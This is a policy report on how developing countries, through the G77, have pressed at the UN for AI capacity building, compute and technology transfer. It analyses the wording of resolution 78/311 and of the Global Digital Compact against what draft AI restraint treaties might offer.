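# Developing countries' demands for AI capacity building and technology transfer at the United Nations, and what draft AI treaties offer them

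## What developing countries ask for, and the UN terms in which they ask

In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, adopted its first resolutions on artificial intelligence (AI). Since then developing countries have used resolutions, group statements and votes at the UN to ask for money, computing power, skills, technology and a say in the rules. Meanwhile, researchers and campaigners have published draft treaties that would limit advanced AI everywhere, including in countries that have almost none of it. Some of these drafts promise benefits to the states that join. If a treaty limiting advanced AI is ever negotiated, its sponsors will have to ask governments with little advanced AI to give up the option of building it. This report describes what those governments want and what the drafts offer them.

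Restraint means the limits a treaty would place on a state's own AI training, chips or research. A benefit clause promises the treaty's parties access, money, technology or help. The familiar precedent for pairing the two is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which offers help with peaceful nuclear energy in return for a promise not to build nuclear weapons.

By 20 November 2026, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Barbados and the UN had called a summit on AI safety for 23 November. One round table was to cover access and inclusion, because developing countries fear missing out on AI's benefits. For the summit, the Secretary-General proposed a risk management framework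 that countries could use to build their own safety institutions. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," said Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies.

### The Group of 77 and the General Assembly

Most developing countries negotiate at the UN through the Group of 77 (G77). According to the group's own history, 77 states founded it on 15 June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), and kept the name as membership grew to 134. China does not consider itself a member but speaks jointly with the group, so their statements are headed "Group of 77 and China". The chair acts as spokesman and rotates every year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Uruguay chairs the group in New York in 2026.

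The G77 makes all its decisions by consensus, without votes. *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (Global Observatory, 2024), by Max-Otto Baumann and Anna Novoselova of the German Institute of Development and Sustainability, draws on interviews with UN delegates, voting patterns and meeting records. It describes a group with no system of written comments and no protocols for meetings, where the only working rule seems to be that members must be in the room to have a say. Many member missions have only a handful of diplomats, so a core of perhaps 10 to 30 states does the work. China, Cuba and Pakistan have more influence than small members, which stay because the group supports some of their proposals even when it blocks others.

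As a result, the group holds together well in public (in a typical year only about 10% of members vote against its majority) and leans towards what nearly all members can support, chiefly transfers from rich countries. Consensus can also hide disagreement. Speaking for the Maldives in September 2025, for example, Naeem thanked Iraq, then in the chair, for its efforts to reach consensus on the group's declaration, but also put a regret on record (Naeem, 2026, *37th Annual Meeting of Senior Officials of the Group of 77*). A G77 statement is therefore good evidence of what no member was willing to block, but weaker evidence of what any one member wants most.

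Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so 134 countries that vote together win nearly every ballot. But under the UN Charter, the Assembly can make recommendations to states, not legislate for them. It can bind the UN itself. It approves the UN budget, to which all members must contribute, and it can set up an expert panel, order a report from the Secretary-General or open negotiations on a treaty. It cannot oblige the United States to license a chip design or Germany to pay into an AI fund. A treaty could impose such obligations, but only on the states that ratify it.

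Resolutions still matter to diplomats because negotiators build each new text largely from phrases that states have accepted before ("agreed language"). A phrase accepted one year tends to reappear the next, and a government that wants to remove it has to explain why it changed its mind.

The Assembly adopts most resolutions by consensus, which means only that no state asked for a vote. A government that dislikes a paragraph may let the text through and then read out a statement dissociating itself from that paragraph. In a recorded vote, every yes, no and abstention goes on the public record. Consensus weakens the wording to what the least willing state will tolerate, but it also means that the states with the money have not refused the text. A vote lets the majority keep its stronger wording, often over the objections of the countries that would have to pay. In 2023, for example, the African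 Group led developing countries to win a vote on international tax cooperation by 125 to 48, with most rich countries opposed, according to Global Observatory. The resolution set up a committee to start work on a binding framework, but did not itself change any country's tax law.

### Capacity building and technology transfer

Capacity building is help that lets a country develop, use and regulate AI itself, through training, institutions, data and infrastructure. The term can cover anything from a two-day workshop to a national computing centre, and this breadth is one reason all countries can vote for it. In a report on how to pay for capacity building, the United Nations Secretary-General counts compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models), data sets, models and digital literacy among the foundations of AI capacity. In a statement that Uruguay delivered in Geneva in July,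 the Group of 77 (2026) asked that capacity building go "beyond isolated training activities" and strengthen universities, research centres, regulators and public administrations.

Technology transfer means passing on equipment, software, models, rights or know-how so that the recipient can use and adapt them. UNCTAD negotiators drafting a code on technology transfer in the 1970s and 1980s defined it as the transfer of systematic knowledge for making a product, applying a process or rendering a service, and excluded the mere sale or lease of goods. By that standard, a ministry that buys chatbot subscriptions or a university that rents time on a foreign cloud has received no technology transfer. A model that local engineers are allowed to copy and alter, together with the training they need to do so, would be much more likely to qualify.

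Capacity building requires money and staff time from the giver, while technology transfer affects the giver's property rights and, in the case of AI, its military and commercial advantage. Rich states have usually found capacity building much easier to promise.

### From "encourages" to "shall"

How strongly a sentence in a UN text or treaty commits anyone depends first on its verb and the type of document.

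| Wording | Usual place | What it commits a state to |
|---|---|---|
| "encourages", "invites" | Resolution | Nothing; it signals approval |
| "calls upon", "urges" | Resolution | Nothing in law, though ignoring it may be awkward |
| "decides" | Resolution | Action by the UN's own bodies, within the UN's budget |
| "should", "shall endeavour to" | Treaty | At most an effort, and a breach is hard to prove |
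| "shall" | Treaty | A legal duty for every party |

Drafters can weaken even a "shall" by adding words such as "as appropriate" or "within available resources". In a General Assembly resolution addressed to states, a "shall" is still only a recommendation.

The UN terms also differ on price. Under "mutually agreed terms", an owner transfers technology only on conditions it accepts, usually commercial ones. A company can insist on the full price, or refuse to sell, and still comply with the wording. "Concessional and preferential terms" are better than market terms, such as a cheap licence, a soft loan or a free copy. Diplomats often combine the two. In the Sustainable Development Goals of 2015, states undertook to promote the transfer of environmentally sound technologies "on favourable terms, including on concessional and preferential terms, as mutually agreed". The words "as mutually agreed"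 largely restore the owner's control over the terms.

The terms of a commitment matter as well as its verb. A provision that says "shall transfer on mutually agreed terms" may deliver less than one with a softer verb and a budget.

A government that signs a transfer clause for AI mostly does not own the technology it is promising. Companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the *Preliminary Report* that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published in July. (Trackers of the field use "notable" for influential or widely used systems.) The Scientific Panel is a UN body of 40 experts who have served in a personal capacity since February 2026. To keep its promise, a government has to buy the technology, compel the company to share it, or persuade the company to share it voluntarily.

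### An older demand

Developing countries were already asking for technology transfer at the UN in the 1970s. On 1 May 1974 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a declaration on a New International Economic Order. The G77 wanted better prices for raw materials, control over natural resources and foreign companies, and access to technology, and the accompanying programme of action called for an international code of conduct on technology transfer. Several Western governments immediately stated reservations. That December the Assembly adopted a Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions; the United States, Britain and West Germany voted against. Negotiations on the technology code ran under UNCTAD from 1978 to 1985. Developing countries wanted the code to be binding, while industrialised countries wanted voluntary guidelines. They also disagreed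 over which restrictions an owner of technology could write into a contract, and over whose law should govern disputes. The text was nearly complete, but states never adopted it.

The demand continued after the code ended. In September 2023, before the Assembly had passed any resolution on AI, G77 members called for affordable connectivity and "more equitable development, access and use" of AI, according to Prensa Latina's *G77+China praises significance of deepening North-South cooperation* (2023). Two years later, in the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2025), the foreign ministers still described the world's technological system as inequitable and asked developed countries for further support, "especially regarding the transfer of technology, capacity building and financing".

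### How wide the AI divide is

The AI divide is the gap, between countries and within them, in access to AI and in the ability to develop and govern it. Compute is the starkest measure. Of the processing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025, 75% was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else, the Scientific Panel reports. That last 10% has to cover Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and India as well as all of Africa and Latin America, so the typical G77 member probably has next to nothing. (The figures also show how odd a partner China is in this coalition. It has more of this compute than all the countries outside the United States and China put together.)

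Model development is similarly concentrated. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The hardware is also hard to get, because a single company holds 80% or more of the world market at several steps of the chip supply chain: ASML in the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in leading-edge production, and Nvidia in AI chip design. The Panel puts the projected 2026 capital spending of the big American cloud companies at about $770 billion, which is roughly three times what the rest of the world spends together and more than any development budget could match.

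AI use has spread further than AI development. More than a billion people talk to AI systems every week, though adoption in what the Panel calls the global South lags far behind that in the global North. Language is part of the problem, because people speak over 7,000 languages and developers build and test models for only a small fraction of them. The Panel estimates that more than 1,000 languages now have the social and digital foundations needed for meaningful inclusion. Models also produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so a country where people speak those languages may get a product that is both worse and more dangerous.

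Gaps in talent and institutions are harder to measure. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Global Issues reported that Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, told reporters that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. The Scientific Panel found that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up with AI.

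The Panel's main point about the divide is that access to AI does not close it. A country that relies on foreign models, clouds and data pipelines may gain access to AI but lose practical control over the technology's standards, safeguards and fit with local needs. The supplier can also threaten to cut the country off.

### Whether a country needs frontier models

In November 2026 the Panel followed its report with a Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building. Countries can use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The second option relies on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The Panel found that a country can adapt such a model at modest cost with rented compute and carefully chosen local data. Data and the rules for handling it have the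 highest reuse value of anything a government might pay for, but they attract the least investment.

Systems built for one task can also do a good deal. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, cites documented benefits in health and agriculture. In July, the Scientific Panel had given the example of India, where AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved the sight of thousands because a care network already existed to treat the patients it identified.

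If a country can get most of what it needs without training a frontier model, it gives up less by agreeing to a ban on training one than the compute figures suggest. A benefit clause that offers only access to someone else's frontier model would also leave much of the need unmet, because the country would still lack the clinics, local data and trained staff.

A negotiator for a developing country might caution against taking this argument too far, citing the Panel's own July report. The Panel wrote there that countries increasingly need compute within their borders for autonomy and leverage, and that access to frontier models is becoming more important for producing the next generation of models. Rented compute does little for autonomy. Using open-weight models is cheap, but it also creates dependence, because companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose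 models and can stop publishing weights whenever they choose. Once someone has downloaded a model, its producer cannot revoke access, which is why open weights appeal to a government worried about foreign control. The producer also cannot monitor misuse or stop a user from removing the safeguards, so anyone drafting a treaty on restraint will want to limit that same freedom from the producer's control.

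Some critics doubt that scientists should settle such matters at all. Tech Policy Press' *UN scientific panel warns of AI concentration but UN's vision entrenches it* argues that how states should build capacity and attract investment is a political question, even if the panel's mandate is called "non-political". Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for the 134-country bloc, makes a milder argument in Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that such panels need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and decline when they lose that balance. The brief is good evidence that cheaper routes exist, but each government must decide whether to be content with them.

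### The six demands

In its July 2026 statement the Group of 77 said that AI's benefits depend on whether developing countries have the "infrastructure, capacities, financing, technology and policy space" to take part. It also insisted that those who already have the most capable technology must not shape the rules alone. That makes six demands, and each suggests a question to put to a treaty text:

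- Infrastructure covers compute, data centres, energy and connectivity. Would the country control any of it, or only rent it?
- Skills and institutions are the people and bodies that can build, test and regulate AI. One-off courses for officials would be a thin answer.
- Financing: who pays, how much, and must they? The G77 itself speaks of "voluntary" options here, so it has not asked for compulsory contributions.
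- Technology means models, software, equipment and know-how that the recipient can adapt. The terms matter as much as the verb.
- Policy space is a state's freedom to choose its own development and technology policies.
- Participation in making the rules means a real share in decisions, including decisions about who gets the benefits.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of a UN expert advisory body, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were parties to all of them and 118 to none. People often quote the second figure too loosely. The Scientific Panel, citing UNCTAD, says 118 countries are "not engaged" in major discussions on AI governance, but the report's sample left out the General Assembly, where all 118 can vote.

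Policy space is the awkward demand for anyone drafting a treaty, because a treaty's restraints deliberately reduce it. A benefit clause can add to a country's infrastructure, skills, money or technology, and a well-designed council can give it a vote. But the Group of 77 called for "full respect for national sovereignty" in the same statement in which it asked for help, so drafters who meet the other five demands generously still have to persuade the Group's members to give up some policy space.

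## The China-led General Assembly resolution of July 2024 on AI capacity building

China led the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI capacity building, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024 as resolution 78/311. The United Nations' *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, a summary of that day's meetings, lists three other texts adopted without a vote, including one proclaiming a World Kiswahili Language Day.

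China and 27 other non-Western states, including Algeria, Cuba, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan, introduced the draft. By the day of adoption, it had more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Russia and Ukraine. Co-sponsoring a draft publicly shows support but does not commit a state to anything. India and Argentina, two large members of the G77, did not co-sponsor it, but neither asked for a vote.

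### The American resolution of March 2024

China's resolution followed one drafted by the United States, number 78/265, which the Assembly had adopted on 21 March as its first resolution on AI. Lederer (2024) reported in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* that the American resolution had 123 co-sponsors, including China. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the American ambassador had worked since December to win China's support, and the drafters accepted comments from 120 countries. Developing countries secured new wording on AI's threat to jobs and recognition that fair access to AI depends on basic infrastructure such as electricity and broadband.

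The American text is mainly about how countries should govern AI. Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024) quotes a senior US official describing its subject as "how to manage AI risks so that we can seize its benefits", with human rights at the centre. *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) lists equitable access, risk management, privacy and protection against misuse among the resolution's aims. The resolution also asks for "internationally interoperable safeguards, practices and standards", meaning national rules compatible enough for systems to cross borders. The Chinese text does not address common standards.

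The two resolutions overlap on the AI divide. The copy of 78/265 kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, states that developing countries "face unique challenges in keeping pace" with AI and stresses the urgency of capacity building and of technical and financial help. China's draft repeated the "unique challenges" phrase almost unchanged and later made those challenges the subject of a report. The United States could hardly object to this agreed language, since it had proposed the words three months earlier.

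### How China's text reached consensus

By May 2024 China was preparing its own resolution, according to The Business Standard's *China prepares UN resolution to tap AI for good*. A spokeswoman for its UN mission said that most developing countries had not fully benefited from AI, and that the new text would complement other countries' initiatives. The draft that reached the UN General Assembly on 25 June has the same wording as the resolution adopted six days later, so any bargaining ended before the draft became an official document.

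The United States took part in the negotiations. After the General Assembly adopted the resolution, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, thanked the United States for its "positive role" throughout. Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the American mission, said the negotiations had made the text "further the vision and approach the U.S. set out in March".

The wording of the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is consistent with both accounts. The preamble says that states should have equal opportunities in AI, but adds "while respecting intellectual property rights and promoting innovation". It notes both the benefits of open models and "the potential risks". It repeatedly uses the American formula "safe, secure and trustworthy" and reaffirms resolution 78/265 by name. The record does not show who asked for which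 phrase, but a government with large AI companies would want qualifications like these before signing on.

The United States and China each had reasons to accept the other's resolution. Neither text was binding, specified an amount of funding or dealt with military AI. Fu called the two complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and the Chinese one as about capacity building. The United States wanted to be recognised for starting the UN's work on AI, and China for championing countries that had fallen behind. Both needed the votes of developing countries, which had no reason to choose between them. The South China Morning Post's *China-led resolution artificial intelligence passes United Nations General Assembly* called the July adoption a diplomatic win for Beijing, much as Axios had called the March one a victory for Washington.

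The consensus had broken down by February 2026, when the United States voted against appointing the Scientific Panel and lost 117 to 2, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The US representative told the Assembly that AI governance was not a matter for the UN to dictate.

### The operative paragraphs

Resolution 78/311 has a preamble, which gives the reasons for it, and 15 numbered operative paragraphs, which contain its requests. The table sets out the operative paragraphs that bear most directly on developing countries' demands.

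| Paragraph | Addressee | Verb | Subject | Money, deadline or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Member states jointly | "Resolves" | Bridging the AI divide | None |
| 2 | Member states; the international community | "Encourages" | National investment; more financing for developing countries | No amount or date |
| 4 | Member states | "Calls upon" | Access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills | None |
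| 5 | Member states, above all those able to help | "Encourages" | Training, technology transfer, laboratories and centres | None |
| 6 | The international community | "Calls upon" | A non-discriminatory business environment | None |
| 7 | Member states | "Encourages" | Open-source AI, languages, bias and competition | None |
| 15 | The Secretary-General | "Requests" | A report on developing countries' challenges | Due in the 2025–26 session; no new money |

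In paragraph 1, member states resolve to bridge the divides "between and within countries" and to cooperate more on capacity building. This includes cooperation among developing countries and "triangular" cooperation, in which a richer country or an international body supports such an exchange. The paragraph assigns no task to any particular state and sets no measure of whether the divide has narrowed.

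Paragraph 2 first encourages every state to write AI into its national development plans and to "make necessary investments", which for developing countries means using their own budgets. It then encourages "the international community" and other interested parties to increase financing and technical assistance, partly through voluntary initiatives, but gives no baseline for the increase. Because this request is addressed to the international community as a whole, no particular government has a duty to pay. The preamble has more favourable wording, "adequate public and private financing", but it does not call on anyone to act.

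Paragraph 5 lists the most concrete forms of help: policy exchanges, technical assistance, staff training, research cooperation, "voluntary joint international research laboratories", capacity-building centres, courses, seminars and workshops. A government could ask a donor for something on this list. The paragraph is aimed in particular at developed countries and "those developing countries in a position to do so". That phrase covers China, which can give help under it without accepting the responsibilities that the UN usually assigns to rich countries.

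The same list includes technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". Resolution 78/311 reaffirms the Sustainable Development Goals but leaves out their mention of "concessional and preferential terms". Although China drafted the resolution and developing countries were its first sponsors, its wording on the price of technology is weaker than the wording rich states accepted in the Goals in 2015.

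Paragraph 7 is even less demanding. States are to "consider the benefits and risks" when they expand the use of open-source AI and digital public infrastructure, "among other methods and business models". It does not require companies to publish models or governments to encourage them to do so. The reference to other business models gives closed commercial systems the same standing as open ones. The paragraph also calls for fair competition in the AI market and for linguistic diversity in training data, which would help countries whose languages current models handle badly.

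The South Centre, a think tank that developing countries run together, read the resolution more generously. In *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*, its executive director, Correa (2024), called the wording on open models and the business environment crucial, because open models can be essential to building AI capacity in developing countries. Correa writes that the resolution "emphasized" the benefits of open models, but the verb in the resolution is "noting". He also credits it with calls for common standards and for protection against cyberattacks, which it does not contain. His list of obstacles is more accurate. It includes the gap in resources between countries, which he thinks will take substantial investment to overcome.

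The words "compute" and "chips" do not appear in the resolution. Paragraph 4 calls on states to expand access to infrastructure, using a stronger verb than the paragraphs on money and technology, but its stated aim is digital connectivity. Fu told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, but paragraph 12 supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in development cooperation. The preamble gives the UN system "an important role" in AI capacity building.

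### Paragraph 6 and American restrictions on technology

Paragraph 6 had the most obvious target of any paragraph in the resolution. It calls on the international community to provide "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" throughout the life cycle of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems.

On the day of the adoption, Fu criticised a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. He called the measures sanctions, asked Washington to lift them and said they did not foster an inclusive business environment. The rule covered investment in China, while exports of goods and know-how from the United States fall under separate controls. The Treasury had also published its proposal only four days before the date on China's draft, so the draft's phrase about the business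 environment probably did not begin as a reply to it. Washington had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the phrase fits those restrictions at least as well.

An article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review (2024) made that connection openly, presenting the resolution as a departure from technological decoupling and "unwarranted export restrictions". The article is good evidence of how the Chinese government wanted people to read the resolution, though not of its legal meaning.

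A wider study of China's language at the UN supports this reading. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) coded passages by theme in 794 speeches by Chinese diplomats from 2024 and 2025. AI overlapped with development 165 times and with governance 121 times, but with hegemony and the West only seven times. China seldom attacks the United States by name when it talks about AI. It often speaks of openness "without building walls", connection without decoupling and equality without discrimination, and its mission's summary of 78/311 highlights the non-discriminatory business environment. The study concludes that China is deliberately vague because broad principles suit many governments and limit scrutiny of its own practices. Theme counts cannot establish a motive, but the pattern fits paragraph 6, which contains a complaint about American policy in words that the United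 States could co-sponsor.

The American reading of the resolution has to be inferred. Arab News reported that the Treasury's draft rule covered investments that could threaten national security, and a government that restricts trade on those grounds will deny that it is discriminating. The resolution's text gives that denial some support. Paragraph 6 applies only to "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, and Washington could refuse to describe a system built by a Chinese military supplier that way. The preamble also excludes military AI from the resolution.

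China can also find support in the wording. The preamble's definition of the life cycle includes "sale" and "procurement", the stages at which export controls take effect. The preamble also notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development. China could apply that to unilateral restrictions, while the United States could reply that its restrictions are lawful. Both readings remain possible because the resolution does not define discrimination or say who would judge it. The paragraph changed nothing in practice, and the US Treasury issued its final investment rule that October.

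Paragraph 6 could help or hurt other developing countries. A university in Zambia that needs advanced chips would benefit if fewer sellers had to apply for licences. But if the Zambian government wanted to reserve public contracts for local AI firms, a foreign supplier, American or Chinese, could quote paragraph 6 against it. Exporters like non-discrimination rules, and Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło note that China's offers of capacity building also present China favourably to future markets for its technology.

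### Why the text leaves out military AI

Under its preamble, the resolution covers only "the non-military domain" and "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. The American resolution has a similar limit. Fu said that the military side of AI also needed international attention. He pointed to the talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons and broadly supported a separate Assembly resolution, which followed in December 2024.

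Leaving military AI out of the resolution made consensus much easier, because governments could support training for civil servants without discussing their weapons. But the same chips can train a crop-disease model or a targeting system, and engineers can adapt the same open-weight model for either. The resolution has no test for distinguishing civilian from military help and no procedure for checking how recipients use it. A supplier that fears diversion can therefore refuse a transfer without going against the text, and a recipient has no agreed way to reassure it.

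### The report that paragraph 15 requested

Only paragraph 15 sets a deadline. It requests the Secretary-General to report to the Assembly's eightieth session (September 2025 to September 2026) on the "unique challenges" that developing countries face in AI capacity building, with recommendations. But the report was to come "within existing resources, processes and documents", so the Secretariat received no extra staff or money for it and could include it in a report written for another purpose.

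It is unclear which document, if any, the Secretariat counts as its response to the July 2024 resolution. Such reports normally begin by naming the resolution that requested them, and the likely candidates name other resolutions. The UN Secretary-General's *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (2025) responds to resolution 78/160. The Secretary-General's *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to the outcomes* (2025), on the information society, responds to a request from 2006. The United Nations report of July 2025 on how to pay for AI capacity building is closest in subject, but it responds to resolution 79/1, the Pact for the Future of September 2024.

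The first two reports do contain evidence on the challenges. The science and technology report uses an UNCTAD index of how ready 170 countries are for new technologies, which combines connectivity, skills, research, industry and access to finance. The widest gap is in skills, where the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states, score less than half as much as developing countries as a whole and less than a third as much as developed ones. Readiness generally rises with income, but India ranks 76 places higher than its income per head would predict, China and the Philippines 49, and Brazil 41. The countries that rank higher than predicted have more research activity and stronger industry. The index covers new technologies in general, so it is only a rough guide to AI, but it lends some support to paragraph 5's emphasis on training and research.

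Building infrastructure would solve less of the connectivity problem than paragraph 4 might suggest. In 2023 about 67% of the world's population used the internet, against 35% in the least developed countries, according to the UN Secretary-General's information society report. Most people who are offline live in areas with adequate coverage. The main barriers are cost, especially of handsets, and a lack of literacy and digital skills. A country could therefore meet its targets for masts and cables and still have a population that cannot use an AI service.

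The UN Secretary-General's science and technology report includes several proposals from UNCTAD that are bolder than anything in resolution 78/311. One is a shared global AI facility to give countries equitable access to infrastructure, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly. Another is a public disclosure system for AI, similar to companies' environmental and social reports. UNCTAD also wants more open data and open-source work, and regional centres of excellence.

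The same report indicates the scale of UN bodies' work. The UN's Economic Commission for Africa and its partners have trained more than 9,000 young people and educators in digital technologies in 14 countries, an average of about 640 per country. An UNCTAD programme for young women scientists has reached just over 34 people since 2020. Neither programme resulted from resolution 78/311, and both cover more than AI. Still, they are a fair guide to the likely results of paragraph 9, which calls on UN agencies to do more for AI capacity building "within their respective mandates and resources".

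China moved faster, holding a workshop in Shanghai with the UN Secretariat for representatives of nearly 40 countries within about two months of the resolution's adoption. It later promoted a Group of Friends, an informal grouping of states, to keep the subject under discussion at the UN.

### The resolution and the six demands

| Demand | What resolution 78/311 offers | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
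| Infrastructure | A call for wider access, mainly to connectivity | A little; nothing on compute |
| Skills and institutions | Training, research cooperation, centres, help with national strategies | Some way, but all voluntary |
| Financing | Encouragement to increase it | A little; no amount and no named payer |
| Technology | Transfer on mutually agreed terms | A little; owners set the conditions |
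| Policy space | Deference to national needs and priorities | Almost all the way |
| Participation in making the rules | Support for "meaningful participation" | A little; no seats or votes |

Policy space scores highest because the resolution imposes little on governments. It states six times, in slightly different words, that capacity building must respect a country's own needs, priorities or circumstances. The main exception is paragraph 6, which would constrain a government that wants to favour its own firms.

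On the other demands, the resolution is useful to developing countries mainly as agreed language. A rich government that co-sponsored it will find it awkward to deny that the AI divide exists or that financing should grow. This is a small but real gain. The gain in skills is firmer because paragraph 5 names specific kinds of help that a ministry can request and a donor can supply cheaply.

Resolution 78/311 asks no one to restrain their AI work, and it contains no limits on training runs, chip licensing, inspections or list of forbidden research. The American resolution of March had gone slightly further by calling on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. Resolution 78/311 reaffirms that text but does not repeat the request. The developing countries that co-sponsored the July resolution gave up nothing, so their support does not show what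 they would want in return for accepting limits on their own AI.

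## The Global Digital Compact of 2024 and the UN bodies it led to

The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on internet access, data, online rights and AI, less than three months after the Chinese-led resolution 78/311. The compact led to the UN's two standing bodies on AI, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The compact's drafts are public, as are several statements the G77 made as the text changed, so readers can trace individual requests from one draft to the next.

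The Compact is an annex to *The Pact for the Future* (UN General Assembly, 2024), a wide-ranging declaration that the Assembly adopted without a vote on 22 September 2024 as resolution 79/1. States "commit" to many things in the Compact, but it does not bind them because it is part of a resolution. The Secretary-General and the President of the Assembly, however, must act on its requests to them. The Compact applies only to the non-military domain, and states are to carry it out while "respecting national policies and priorities".

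The Compact had broad but not universal support. At the opening of the summit, Russia submitted an amendment to the Pact, with Belarus and North Korea among its sponsors, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). The Republic of Congo, on behalf of the African Group, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment, and the Assembly agreed. Russia and Argentina then dissociated themselves from the Compact, according to CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China*.

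### The provisions on AI

The paragraphs that matter most to developing countries use verbs of very different strength.

| Paragraph | Subject | Verb | What states say they will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (l) | Money, skills and technology | "will" | Strengthen partnerships to provide them, with technology "on mutually agreed terms" |
| 17 (a) | Open models | "commit" | Develop and maintain open software, data and AI by 2030 |
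| 21 (f) | Technology transfer | "commit" | Promote it by 2030 "on mutually agreed terms" |
| 50 | Participation | "recognize the need" | Give all countries "full and equal representation" in AI governance |
| 56 | New bodies | "commit" | Establish the Scientific Panel and start the Global Dialogue |
| 60 | Capacity building | "encourage" | Form partnerships that widen access to open models, "open training data and compute" |
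| 62 | Infrastructure and data | "will promote" | Cooperate on data sets and "affordable compute resources" |
| 63 | Financing | "encourage", "request" | Invest more, and have the Secretary-General develop voluntary options |

The Compact goes further than resolution 78/311 in some ways. It twice names compute, which the resolution never mentions, as something developing countries should be able to get. The resolution asked states only to "consider the benefits and risks" of open models, whereas paragraph 17 of the Compact commits them to developing open systems. The same part of the Compact counts AI models that people can freely use and adapt among "digital public goods", and such models come close to real technology transfer.

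These commitments are weak because no particular party has to carry them out. Paragraph 17 relies on "multistakeholder cooperation" among governments, companies, academics and civil society, so no particular government or company has to publish anything. Paragraph 63 looks for investment "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy". Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact Back-sliding to a Failed Free Market Playbook* criticises this reliance on private money, arguing that market mechanisms have already failed to close the gap in internet access. It cites figures from GSMA, the mobile operators' association, showing that in 2023 only 5% of the world's people lacked mobile broadband coverage, but another 38% had coverage and did not use it.

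### How the text changed

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia co-facilitated the negotiations on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024). A "zero draft" came out on 1 April, followed by revisions on 15 May, 26 June and 11 July. The third revision is the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024).

| Version | Technology transfer | AI fund | Who would discuss AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
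| Zero draft | One passage of three says "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms" | Global Fund with a $100 million target | Experts, including those from government AI safety institutes |
| First revision | "Voluntary" gone; all three say "on mutually agreed terms" | Fund with an initial $100 million | Government experts on AI safety and governance |
| Second revision | Unchanged | Fund with no sum | Member states |
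| Third revision | The phrase added to a new general principle | No fund; the Secretary-General invited to develop options | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
| Adopted text | As in the third revision | The Secretary-General requested to develop voluntary options | As in the third revision |

### The price of technology

The Group of 77 (G77) stated its position before the Compact was drafted. On 12 February 2024 it called for technology transfer "on favorable terms" and proposed an international technology framework that would give developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies. At the end of that month the G77 asked for a way to monitor whether developing countries received money, technology and training.

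The zero draft contained neither the framework nor the favourable terms. Two of its three main passages on technology transfer had no conditions. The third, paragraph 17, referred to "the voluntary transfer of digital technologies on mutually agreed terms". Four days later the G77 complained of "excessive caveating of technology transfer language", said it went beyond the 2030 Agenda (the plan that contains the Sustainable Development Goals), and called it "unacceptable".

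The complaint was right that "voluntary" was an extra condition, but the Goals already used the words "as mutually agreed" about technology. The zero draft left out the phrase "concessional and preferential terms", which appears in the same sentence of the Goals, and the G77 did not ask for it by name in its statement.

In May, the co-facilitators removed "voluntary" but added "on mutually agreed terms" to the two passages that had lacked it. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) described the addition as "consistent language". The G77 had objected to one passage qualified in this way, and there were now three. Removing "voluntary" made little difference, because mutually agreed terms already let an owner refuse. The next day, the G77 nevertheless praised the shorter draft and noted an effort to include several of its key points, but said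 it would have to examine the text more closely.

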